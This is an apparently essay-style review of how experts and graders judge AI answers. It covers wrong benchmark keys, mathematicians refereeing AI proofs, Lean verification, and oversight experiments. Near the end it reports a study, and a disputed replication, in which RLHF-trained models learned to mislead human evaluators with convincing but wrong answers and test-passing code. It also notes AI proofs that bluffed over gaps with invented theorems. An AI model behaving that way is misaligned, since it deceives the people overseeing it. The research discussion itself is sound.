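The selection of questions for a larger test, Humanity's Last Exam, had nearly the opposite effect. The test has 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to classics and was meant to be hard for the best models. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain that they first gave every proposed question to leading models of late 2024, such as GPT-4o, and passed on to human reviewers only those the models failed. Of more than 70,000 attempted submissions, about 13,000 reached the reviewers.

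A model is marked wrong if it doesn't know the answer, but also if it knows the answer and the key is wrong. Questions with wrong keys therefore pass this filter almost every time. If 3% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong keys and all of them got through, those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that survived. This estimate is rough, since some submissions were presumably new versions of earlier ones. The better the models are, the larger the share of surviving questions with wrong keys, because fewer sound questions get through.

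The human reviewers could have removed the wrong answer keys, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. So a question that takes a specialist an hour to solve could pass review when only its author had solved it.

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, used its own software and a team of experts to check the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found published evidence that directly conflicted with 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points). FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail.

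An answer key that conflicts with the literature is not always wrong. One question asked what adult snakeflies eat, and its author ruled out some New Zealand species as food on the grounds that nobody had ever found a snakefly there. An insect encyclopedia records that people introduced snakeflies to New Zealand about a century ago, but they did not become established. The author's reason was false, but the answer may still be right if nobody recorded what those few insects ate. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* does not call all the disputed answers wrong, which leaves room for such cases.

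Phan and colleagues responded with their own checks in a later version of their paper. They estimated the rate of expert disagreement with the key at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for a subset on biology, chemistry and health. They also let question authors answer the reviewers' objections. When one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed, the 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, so much of the apparent disagreement between the two groups is about how many experts must object.

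I am wary of reading any of these figures as the share of wrong keys, because the GPQA specialists often disagreed with a key and then found that the mistake was their own.

 

The makers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting, and have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. FutureHouse published its own vetted subset of the chemistry and biology questions. Scores on these sets are not comparable with scores on the original exam, because removing bad questions may raise a model's score by several points even if the model has not improved.

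### What physicists found when they checked the misses

In 2026, Ansari and colleagues, a Yale-led team, did a similar audit of six physics tests. They gave each disputed question to a physicist from the right subfield, who first decided whether the question was well posed and the key correct, and then whether the model or the grading program had made the mistake.

On three tests drawn from public sources, the physicists examined 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, a 2026 model, had apparently failed on every attempt. They attributed four of these failures to the model and the rest to faults in the questions, the answer keys or the grading programs.

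One question has a rope tied around three identical balls on a smooth surface, with a fourth ball resting on top, and asks for the tension in the rope if each ball weighs P. The centres of the four balls form a regular tetrahedron, so the top ball presses on each lower ball with a force of P/√6, of which the horizontal part is P/(3√2). The rope pulls each lower ball inwards with √3 times its tension T. Setting the two equal gives:

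T = P/(3√6)

The model's answer equaled the one in the key, (√6/18)P, or about 0.136P, but was in a different form. The grading program compared how the two expressions were written and gave the model zero.

The audit raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam from 47.3% to 78.7%, entirely because it removed questions. The number of questions fell from 202 to 116, while the average number of right answers fell from about 96 to about 91. Ansari and colleagues had chosen to audit questions that the model always failed, so removing almost any of them would have raised its score, whether or not the physicists were right about the flaws.

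Their results on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, are more convincing. They repaired 29 of the 50 questions, a striking number given that other specialists had written the test. They dropped only one question and used the same grading method before and after, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Some repairs may have made a question easier by spelling out an assumption, though the physicists tried to avoid this.

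### Fifty unpublished calculations

The keys in *TheoPhysEval* came from physicists who had good reason to know the answers. Many had taken a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed some of the conditions, so they could get a new result by adapting their earlier work. One needed about a day to adapt a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. Most answers were numbers that nobody could guess.

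GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, got 49 of the 50 problems right when it could search the web. The first count was lower because the organisers thought it had made errors on several more problems. They took these back to the physicists who had supplied them, and the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

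*TheoPhysEval* does not identify these problems, so outsiders can't check the corrections. The physicists also knew Astra's answer when they rechecked their work, and may have stopped looking for errors once they reached it. But two separate calculations are unlikely to produce the same long decimal by accident, and the physicists could presumably point to the step they got wrong. This is much stronger evidence than a specialist changing their mind about an essay.

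The organisers describe how they corrected the key for a problem about π. Solvers start from a known series for π and use a formula from string theory to find a new one. They then have to determine whether the new series converges faster, and how far each series is from π after ten terms. The formula contains a whole number N, which sets how many terms to subtract, but the question did not give its value. A physicist who chose N = 1 would get a different series from one who chose N = 2, even if both calculated correctly.

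An automated analysis of the answers found the error in the key after the final runs. The key now accepts the results for both values the models had chosen, and the organisers advise checking by hand any answer that uses another value. Claude Opus 5.5 still failed the problem because it drew a wrong conclusion about how quickly the series converges.

Even Astra's one remaining error is debatable. The question showed a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it, with no derivative above first order and no more than five terms. The intended equation used derivatives of order 1/5 and 1/3, which are valid but unusual, and a term that depended on the curve's value one unit of time earlier. The organisers concede that a strict reader might call this unfair. But they would have accepted any equation that fitted the curve well, and no model found one.

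The weaker models made more obvious mistakes. On the black hole problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the original paper and used its five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. A specialist would have been right to reject those answers, and would also have learned that the models had used a method without understanding what it depended on.

### Why mistaken rejections take over as models improve

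An expert who judges weak and strong models equally well will still be wrong much more often when marking a strong model's answer as an error. Suppose the expert rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. These rates are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact values. The table applies them to 100 answers.

| Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Share of rejections that are mistaken | Answers accepted |
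|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 5 | 14% | 65 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 40% | 80 |
| 5 | 3 | 9.5 | 76% | 87.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 9.9 | 94% | 89.5 |

If an expert rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the share of rejections that are mistaken depends on how many answers are wrong. When 50 of 100 answers are wrong, the expert rejects 35 on average, 5 of them by mistake. When only 5 are wrong, the expert rejects 12.5 on average, 9.5 of them by mistake. The expert's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second has fewer wrong answers to reject and more right ones to reject by mistake. At these rates, most rejections are mistaken once fewer than one answer in seven is wrong.

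The last column also shows that the same habits lead the expert to overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. The expert accepts 65 answers from the weakest model, which got only 50 right, but 87.5 from a model that got 95 right. The expert switches from overrating to underrating when a fifth of the answers are wrong. Even a model that got every answer right would score only 90 with this expert.

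In practice the rates would change. A better model's remaining errors are probably harder to spot, which would make the expert's rejections even less reliable. An expert who has learned to trust a model, however, may reject fewer of its right answers but miss more of its wrong ones.

If 5% of the answers in a written key are wrong, a model that knows everything will score about 95%, and all of its recorded mistakes will be errors in the key. The same errors would hardly affect the score of a model that fails half the questions, because it would have missed many of the affected questions anyway.

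### Other reasons for giving too little credit

Faulty answer keys and unclear questions are the best-documented reasons why models get too little credit for what they understand. There is also experimental evidence that some experts rate work lower because it is labeled as AI, as radiologists did in a 2021 experiment. Other explanations are plausible but have less evidence.

An expert may reject a correct argument because it uses an unfamiliar method. To guard against this, *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad-level physics problems, has graders follow the model's own derivation instead of matching it to the official one, because many problems have several valid solutions. This precaution is sensible, but it does not show how often experts make this mistake without it.

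The law professors tended to prefer longer answers, so a short one may do badly in a comparison. Graders who award marks for working will also penalise a model that gives only the result. But *Physics postgraduate teaching assistants' grading approaches* (2016) found that most of the assistants gave a brief student solution a higher mark than a detailed one whose two visible mistakes cancelled out. The brief solution might have concealed mistakes, but it gave the assistants less to object to. If experts treat models like students, they could give short answers too much credit as well as too little.

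Experts may also judge a new model by what they remember of an old one. This seems very likely, given how quickly models have changed, but no study appears to have tested it directly. An experiment could show specialists the same answers, labelled as coming from either a 2023 or a 2026 model. Faulty tests may also help old impressions persist. Ansari and colleagues began their audit because models had low published scores in advanced physics, while physicists who used them reported that they were good at it.

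### Settling a disputed key

Humanity's Last Exam instructs its automatic grader to compare each answer with the key and not to argue for any other answer. This makes grading consistent and prevents persuasive wrong answers from swaying the grader. But when the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets no credit, and the error goes unreported.

*PhysScope* (2026), which covers physics problems with diagrams, uses a better rule. Its grader must send any conflict with the key to a person for review, and may not make up a zero or a pass. Under the rules of *PHYRD* (2026), a test based on reproducing physics research, the reviewer checks both the answer and the key against the question as given to the model, investigates any suspected fault in the question before blaming the model, and applies the decision to every model. One question asked for "logarithmic derivatives with respect to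 N", which could mean derivatives with respect to N or to its logarithm. The reviewers accepted answers that stated either reading and used it consistently.

The main weakness of these procedures is that the reviewer usually sees both answers first. A fluent derivation can persuade a specialist that the key is wrong when it isn't. It would be safer to have another specialist solve the problem without seeing either answer, and then look for the first step where the derivations differ. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the disputed steps. If competent specialists still disagree, as physicians often do, the question has no settled answer and should not count for or against a model.

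Reviewers should also check some of the answers that matched the key, because checking only the misses can raise a score but never lower it. In the example above, a perfect review of the rejections would lift the strong model from 87.5 to 97, close to its true 95. It would lift the weak model from 65 to 70, further from its true 50, because it would miss the 20 wrong answers the expert had accepted. Wrong answers are less likely to match the key in *TheoPhysEval*, where a model would have to give the same wrong decimal as the physicist. On a question with four options, a model can easily pick the same wrong option as the question's writer and get a mark for it.

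## Mathematicians refereeing AI proofs

An examiner can check a numerical answer against a key, though the key is sometimes wrong. A proof is harder to mark because a correct one may look nothing like the examiner's own. Someone who knows the field has to read it step by step, and one false step can invalidate it. First Proof, a project research mathematicians launched in 2026, organises this kind of reading for AI-generated proofs.

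### February: ten problems and no marks

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one in about five pages or less but had put nothing online, so a model could not look up the answer. They released their solutions on 13 February. They set no marking scheme and warned that marking would be difficult, because a question can have several valid proofs or counterexamples and only a human expert could assess them at the time.

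Anyone could try the problems, and specialists discussed the attempts informally. Many of the posted proofs were convincing but wrong. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and had trouble telling which of its own proofs were right. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (20 February 2026) gives five of them (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) a high chance of being correct. OpenAI at first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

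That was a false acceptance. An OpenAI researcher wrote that problems 4 and 6 were in fields that many of the staff knew. Problem 2 was about representation theory, and perhaps fewer of them could read that proof closely. The attempts were also a poor test of what the model could do alone, because staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry and, for some problems, picked the best of several proofs.

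### June: thirty referees

For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees, three for each of ten new problems (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were harnesses, programs that call models many times to plan, write and check a proof. ProofCouncil, from a team based mostly at ETH Zürich, and a harness from UCLA both relied mainly on the same GPT-5.5 Pro model. Momus, from Princeton, used Gemini 3.1 Pro and had technical faults. Newer models have since overtaken all of these systems.

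Each system had 24 hours and no human help. A server error cost ProofCouncil one problem, which left 39 solutions to grade.

The people who wrote the problems had already tried them on several models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and a weaker version of GPT-5.5, and none had solved any of the final ten. Selecting problems that models fail can favour those whose official answers are wrong, as with Humanity's Last Exam. To guard against that, a specialist refereed every human solution too.

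The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger. The referees still knew that an AI had written every solution, so this prevented favouritism between systems but not a general prejudice against AI. Two or three referees read each solution, which works out at about three solutions per referee over a two-day meeting. They used four grades:

- **Essentially flawless:** the only objections are about style.
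- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but a flaw in carrying it out needs significant work.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two grades counted as passes, so the most important boundary was between minor and major revisions. When some referees asked where it lay, the organisers told them to imagine that a mathematician with the relevant knowledge had corrected the error. If the referee would be confident enough not to check the correction, the revision was minor. This is a good test because it makes referees decide whether the missing step is routine, a question they could easily skip when giving a general impression of quality.

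Under a second rule, a correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 followed a paper by the mathematician Richard Schwartz, in places line by line, and even reused the labels in his argument without citing him. A journal would probably have rejected it at once, but the referees passed it under this rule because the mathematics was right.

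### What passed

The editors combined the referees' reports into one verdict per solution. They rated 5 solutions essentially flawless, 12 as needing minor revisions and 3 as needing major revisions, and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil produced passing solutions to six problems, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness to five each, and Momus to one. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best system at "six or seven". ProofCouncil might well have passed the problem it lost to the server error, since ChatGPT did.

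The people who wrote each problem had to describe its difficulty in writing before the test, so they could not decide afterwards that it had been easy. For six problems they gave a working time.

| Problem | Time for people, according to the authors | Solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of full time | 0 of 4 |
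| Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

How long mathematicians had taken to prove a result was a poor guide to whether the systems could prove it. Two systems gave essentially flawless proofs of a result that had taken two mathematicians months, but no system could prove a metric geometry result that had taken one mathematician a few days. People tend to treat success on a hard task as evidence of general ability, and a specialist who did so here would have expected far too much of the systems on the metric geometry problem.

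The comparison is a little unfair to the people, though. The two mathematicians who worked on the lattice problem were trying to prove a broader conjecture and realised only during a second attempt that they could prove something stronger. The AI systems were given the finished statement and only had to prove it.

### Where the referees disagreed

The two referees disagreed about ProofCouncil's proof in computability theory. One called it essentially flawless, while the other wanted minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The first referee thought the proof's overview of its strategy was misleading or false, but did not count this against the proof because no later step depended on the overview.

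A more serious debate concerned ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8, which was about matroids, structures that generalise the idea of independence in geometry and algebra. The proof relied on a claim that ProofCouncil attributed to the literature, but one of the two cited works proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, spent a long time looking for a proof and came up with some ideas. They agreed about what was missing but disagreed about how much credit to give a strategy that might work if someone else did the hardest part. Some wanted major revisions and others wanted rejection, and the editors rejected the solution.

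A referee also placed ChatGPT's solution on von Neumann algebras "between requiring major revisions and outright rejection". But the editors' summaries describe no case in which one referee passed a solution that another failed. By this measure, the mathematicians agreed much more than the physicians did, though they worked in the same room and could ask each other for clarification, so their verdicts were not fully independent.

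The main reason is probably that a referee who finds a false step in a proof can point to it, and the others can check. All three referees found the same problem in ChatGPT's metric geometry solution. ChatGPT cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem.

Agreement that a proof passes is less reassuring, because every referee may have missed the same error. One referee who passed the UCLA harness's proof about lattices warned that its technical arguments were so mixed together and poorly motivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

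### Careful where it is easy

Abouzaid and colleagues describe a pattern across the referees' reports, in which the AI solutions tended to set out the routine parts in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest step. They might justify that step only with an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that did not contain the result.

The UCLA harness's solution to problem 9 carefully explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 was pleasant to read, but it spent a long time on easy material and covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that cited important but irrelevant works.

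Mathematicians usually skip steps that they expect their readers to fill in, so readers learn to take brevity as a sign that a step is easy. That habit can mislead them when they read these AI solutions, where a brief step often meant that the system had no proof. A busy referee could therefore start with the shortest paragraph at the hardest point and look up whatever it cites.

Problem 3 shows how this works in detail. Suppose you toss several biased coins, each of which lands heads with probability p. Each coin has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The total weight of the coins that land heads is then p on average. The problem asks for which values of p the following is true, however the weight is divided:

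chance that the weight of the heads is at least p ≥ p

With three coins of equal weight and p = 0.4, one head gives a weight of only 0.333, so reaching 0.4 takes at least two heads. The chance of getting them is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so the claim fails. With p = 0.3, one head is enough, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. But the calculation for p = 0.3 covers only equal weights, and a proof has to cover every way of dividing the weight.

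Examples like the first rule out every value of p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The difficulty is in the range up to 1/3, which ChatGPT claimed to settle in three steps:

1. A first lemma (a preliminary result) compares coins of unequal weight with coins of equal weight, so that only equal weights need checking.
2. A second lemma estimates how often equally weighted coins reach their average.
3. Together, the lemmas show that the claim holds for every p up to 1/3.

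The referees found the third step straightforward and apparently correct, but ChatGPT did not prove either lemma. It cited published sources that do not contain them and did not explain how they might follow from those sources. It treated the first lemma as a known result, though even a weaker form of it would imply a version of Csóka's conjecture, which is open. Both referees recommended rejection.

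A reader from another field could follow the outline, find nothing wrong with the deduction and accept the proof. But a specialist had reason to be suspicious before reading it. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who posed the problem, had proved the claim only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. They suspected that the full range up to 1/3 might be about as hard as that conjecture, which nobody has fully proved in almost 40 years.

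The UCLA harness relied on a similar comparison of weights, and the referees found a counterexample to it. ProofCouncil proved the inequality only for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a further family of values that appeared to be new. It did not identify the connection to the conjecture, but all three referees recommended minor revisions.

Some errors were harder to see. Problem 5 asked whether an equation for a quantity constantly disturbed by random noise could have more than one stable long-run distribution. ChatGPT argued that it could not, but the argument needed a property, which ChatGPT called the "key point", to hold from every starting point. The theorem it cited guarantees this only from "almost every" starting point, which allows a negligible set of exceptions, and a second distribution could be concentrated on those exceptions. The editors noted that a non-expert would find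 this error hard to isolate.

### October: losing points for wrong proofs

In June, a system got no better grade for admitting a gap in its proof than for bluffing. ProofCouncil made real progress on Guth's problem and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. ChatGPT submitted its invented theorem as a complete proof. Both solutions got the same grade.

The October round scored solutions from −1 to 1, with negative scores for wrong ones. According to First Proof (2026), the purpose was to encourage systems to give no answer instead of an incorrect one. Suppose that a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. A system that is right with probability q can then expect this score if it submits:

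q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

This is positive only when q is more than one-half, so a system does best by submitting only the proofs it rates as more likely right than wrong. It therefore has to estimate whether its own proofs are correct. Specialists need the same ability from an assistant, because a wrong proof can take them days to assess, while a blank takes no time.

Thirty referees graded five systems on ten new problems, again without knowing which system wrote each solution. They scored correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately, so June's rule about badly written proofs was no longer needed. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that a solution counted as correct if it scored 0.5 or more.

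GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, which now used Astra along with other models, solved nine for $1,888. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The systems' progress since June is probably real, though the problems were different from June's, and with so few of them a change of one or two means little.

At the other extreme, a harness built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, made major errors in every solution. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) also shows that Anthropic's harness, Siege, submitted nothing for some problems, which the new scoring was meant to encourage.

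The separate scores show that correctness had little to do with the other qualities referees value. Seven of Astra's 10 solutions were correct, but only 4 had adequate citations. ProofCouncil solved nearly every problem, yet about a third of its solutions got negative scores for exposition. An expert who judged these proofs by their writing would have underrated the mathematics.

### Models that check proofs

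Since referees are scarce, developers often have a model check the proofs. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues built a harness called Ansatz, in which one instance of a model proposes steps and another reviews them. On the June problems, the Ansatz reviewer accepted complete proofs of nine out of ten, including the metric geometry problem that no system had solved in the official test. The researchers note that this is not the same as expert validation. Without expert reports on those nine proofs, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better mathematics and how much from a lenient reviewer.

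In the June round, several harnesses tried to check their own citations, but the referees still found many that were missing or wrong. A model that reviews a proof may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote it, particularly if both treat the same nonexistent theorem as real.

### What a proof checker settles

To use a proof checker such as Lean, a person or an AI writes the statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel does not estimate whether an argument is plausible, so the proof must include any steps that a paper would cover with "by standard arguments".

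In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), the forensic psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui describes submitting a faulty 60-page proof that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for an error, saying that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain one, and suggested writing the argument in Lean.

When Fukui formalized the proof in Lean with the help of AI coding agents, one step failed. The manuscript had shown that certain expressions were not squares as polynomials, and concluded from this that their values were never square numbers. This does not follow, because t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial but equals 1, a square number, when t = 0. Fukui had to write the missing claim as a separate assumption in Lean, which made it obvious that the manuscript had not proved it.

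The reviewer was right, but had predicted the outcome from how earlier attempts had turned out. A reviewer who always reasons this way will also reject the rare correct proof. Lean's result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how likely it seemed to be correct.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. Alpöge published more than 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no paper. By the next day, other people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers, it had passed several independently written checkers, and two Lean organisations had certified it.

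### What it leaves to experts

A checker shows that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that this is the statement they meant. The Riemann hypothesis was nearly formalized incorrectly. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so its library assigns one there, which nobody had chosen deliberately. If that value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false, because the function would have had an artificial zero with real part 1. Mathematicians worked out that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point anyway. They settled this before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

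Experts also have to check what else the proof assumes. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites audits in which weak checks let through proofs with hidden axioms, including the one Lean uses as a placeholder for a missing proof. Listing a proof's axioms is quick, but someone has to do it. A formal proof may also cover only some of the results in the accompanying paper.

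In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three manuscripts that shared a sign error and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs on this scale are normal in research mathematics.

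Experts also judge whether a result is new or important. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The model had found solutions in published papers that Bloom hadn't known about. Lean could have verified all of those proofs without showing that they were already published.

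Finally, mathematicians can be certain that a proof is correct before anyone understands it. Alpöge wrote of not yet having mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument. Within a week other people had cut the proof to about 113,000 lines, and some began writing guides for human readers. Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why. Mathematicians have a practical reason to close that gap, since they can't easily apply a method to another problem if they don't know what makes it work.

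Once an AI can write a correct paper, the paper is also weaker evidence that its human authors understand it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 edition to include a video of an author explaining the work. The video is meant to test the author separately from the text, but it is a fairly weak test because the author can rehearse the explanation and nobody can interrupt with a question.

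### Whether a new proof shows understanding

The best argument that ProofCouncil understands the mathematics is its solution to the problem about random noise. Three mathematicians with different expertise took four to five weeks to prove the result. ProofCouncil took another route, used one of the same technical tools in a different way, and obtained a stronger intermediate result than theirs. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless. They would have rejected the proof for one serious gap, so a system can't do this just by sounding like a mathematician. If understanding is competence that carries over to new cases, this proof is much better evidence of it than a good explanation of a known theorem.

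The solutions that borrowed from Schwartz still deserve some credit. His problem involved a different kind of map from the one in his paper, so nobody could quote his theorem directly. Before the test, he wrote that an AI without its own proof would have to recognise that his paper was relevant, understand the proofs and translate them. Three systems translated them successfully.

The opposing view is that a proof is a product of understanding only when a person writes it. The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that proofs are valuable mainly as a means to it. One referee found that ChatGPT's correct proof about lattices followed the same general strategy as the human one, but "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". A harness can also generate many arguments and discard the ones that fail its checks, so it might reach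 a proof through repeated attempts without understanding why the proof works.

I don't think persistence alone is a strong objection, because mathematicians also try many ideas that fail, and a system still has to propose good candidates. Astra also found its seven solutions for $36, which would pay for less blind search than the $1,888 ProofCouncil spent on nine.

The uneven results are a bigger problem. In the same test, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave an essentially flawless proof about lattices but made up the theorem it needed in metric geometry. Similarly, GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme but not use it. A model's success on one task is therefore weaker evidence that it will succeed on the next than a person's would be.

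Published successes are even less informative when nobody knows how many attempts failed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem, and required proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Someone who had read only those two proofs might have expected Astra to solve many more.

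First Proof's referees could have learned more about the systems by asking questions, but each system had only one attempt at each problem, with no follow-up. The lattice problem, for example, concerns a tree-shaped network with a number at each point, and assumes that exactly one point has a number smaller than its count of neighbours. A referee could have asked which step of the proof uses the "exactly one" assumption, and whether the result still holds with two such points. Someone who understands the proof should be able to say where it would fail, and the referee could check that answer against the proof.

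## Expert raters in training and oversight experiments

The mathematicians at First Proof had two days to referee about three proofs each. People whose ratings train a model often have only a few minutes per answer, and RLHF then trains the model to produce the kinds of answers they approved. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

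### Approval and correctness

The researchers trained two small models, both now obsolete. One, based on Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other, based on Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote Python programs. Both tasks had ground truth. Three to five readers with no time limit had established the correct answer to each question, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests (34 on average).

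Wen and colleagues distinguished correctness, how often an output was right, from approval, how often an evaluator thought it was right. During training, automatic substitutes replaced the evaluators. For the reading questions, these were programs trained to predict people's ratings, either of similar arguments (the "task-specific" reward) or of chatbot answers in general. For programming, the model received a reward for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

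Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each reading question, with access to the passage, and 10 minutes for each program, which they could run.

| | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
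| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse on the reading questions than the 50% expected by chance.

The evaluators put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But those programs were harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

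The evaluators were competent but not leading specialists. Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork for the reading questions, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience evaluated the programs. The study did not vary expertise or time, so it doesn't show how much more of either would have helped.

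### A partial repetition

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of that study's training and reported serious faults in it. The training program had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The program that assigned the rewards was never given the passages. In the rerun, the model ended up choosing the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

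A model that has to answer without the full passage can't learn to be right, so it can earn more reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, since real raters can't check long texts. That is a fair point about raters, but it doesn't explain why the model should have to answer without the full passage.

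The table's figures still describe how those people judged those outputs, but it is now unclear whether ordinary RLHF would produce such outputs. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but think the original experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens. They did not repeat the human ratings or rerun training with the task-specific reward, which produced the 58.5%. Nobody appears to have published a version of the experiment with leading specialists as raters.

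### Planted errors in an AI judge's scores

Raters who check an AI's verdicts can make the same mistakes as raters who check its answers. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured this by planting errors. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the scores and reasons given by an AI judge running on Gemini 3 Flash, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores.

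The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores. The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 altered scores and with 10% of the AI's correct ones. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two, and they noticed undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% against 40%).

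The experts changed their own scores in only 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of cases where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. But the planted errors were only in the AI's scores, so an expert who had already scored the video sensibly was right to keep that score. Because counting revisions will miss many of the errors that reviewers notice, researchers should ask reviewers directly whether they noticed an error.

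In this design, recording the expert's own score first shows what they thought before the AI could influence them and makes any later change visible. The catch rates also help teams decide how many people should check each item. If three experts worked independently at these rates, at least one would object to 82% of the planted errors, but also to 27% of the correct scores. A team that acts on any single objection therefore needs a quick way to dismiss false alarms. The actual gain from adding experts would be smaller, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch.

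All twelve experts missed one real error. A biology video placed DNA replication in prophase I of meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but DNA replicates before the division begins. The AI judge flagged the error, while one expert commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The experts specialized in teaching, and adding more of them would not have made up for the lack of a biologist.

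### Confident programmers and silent defects

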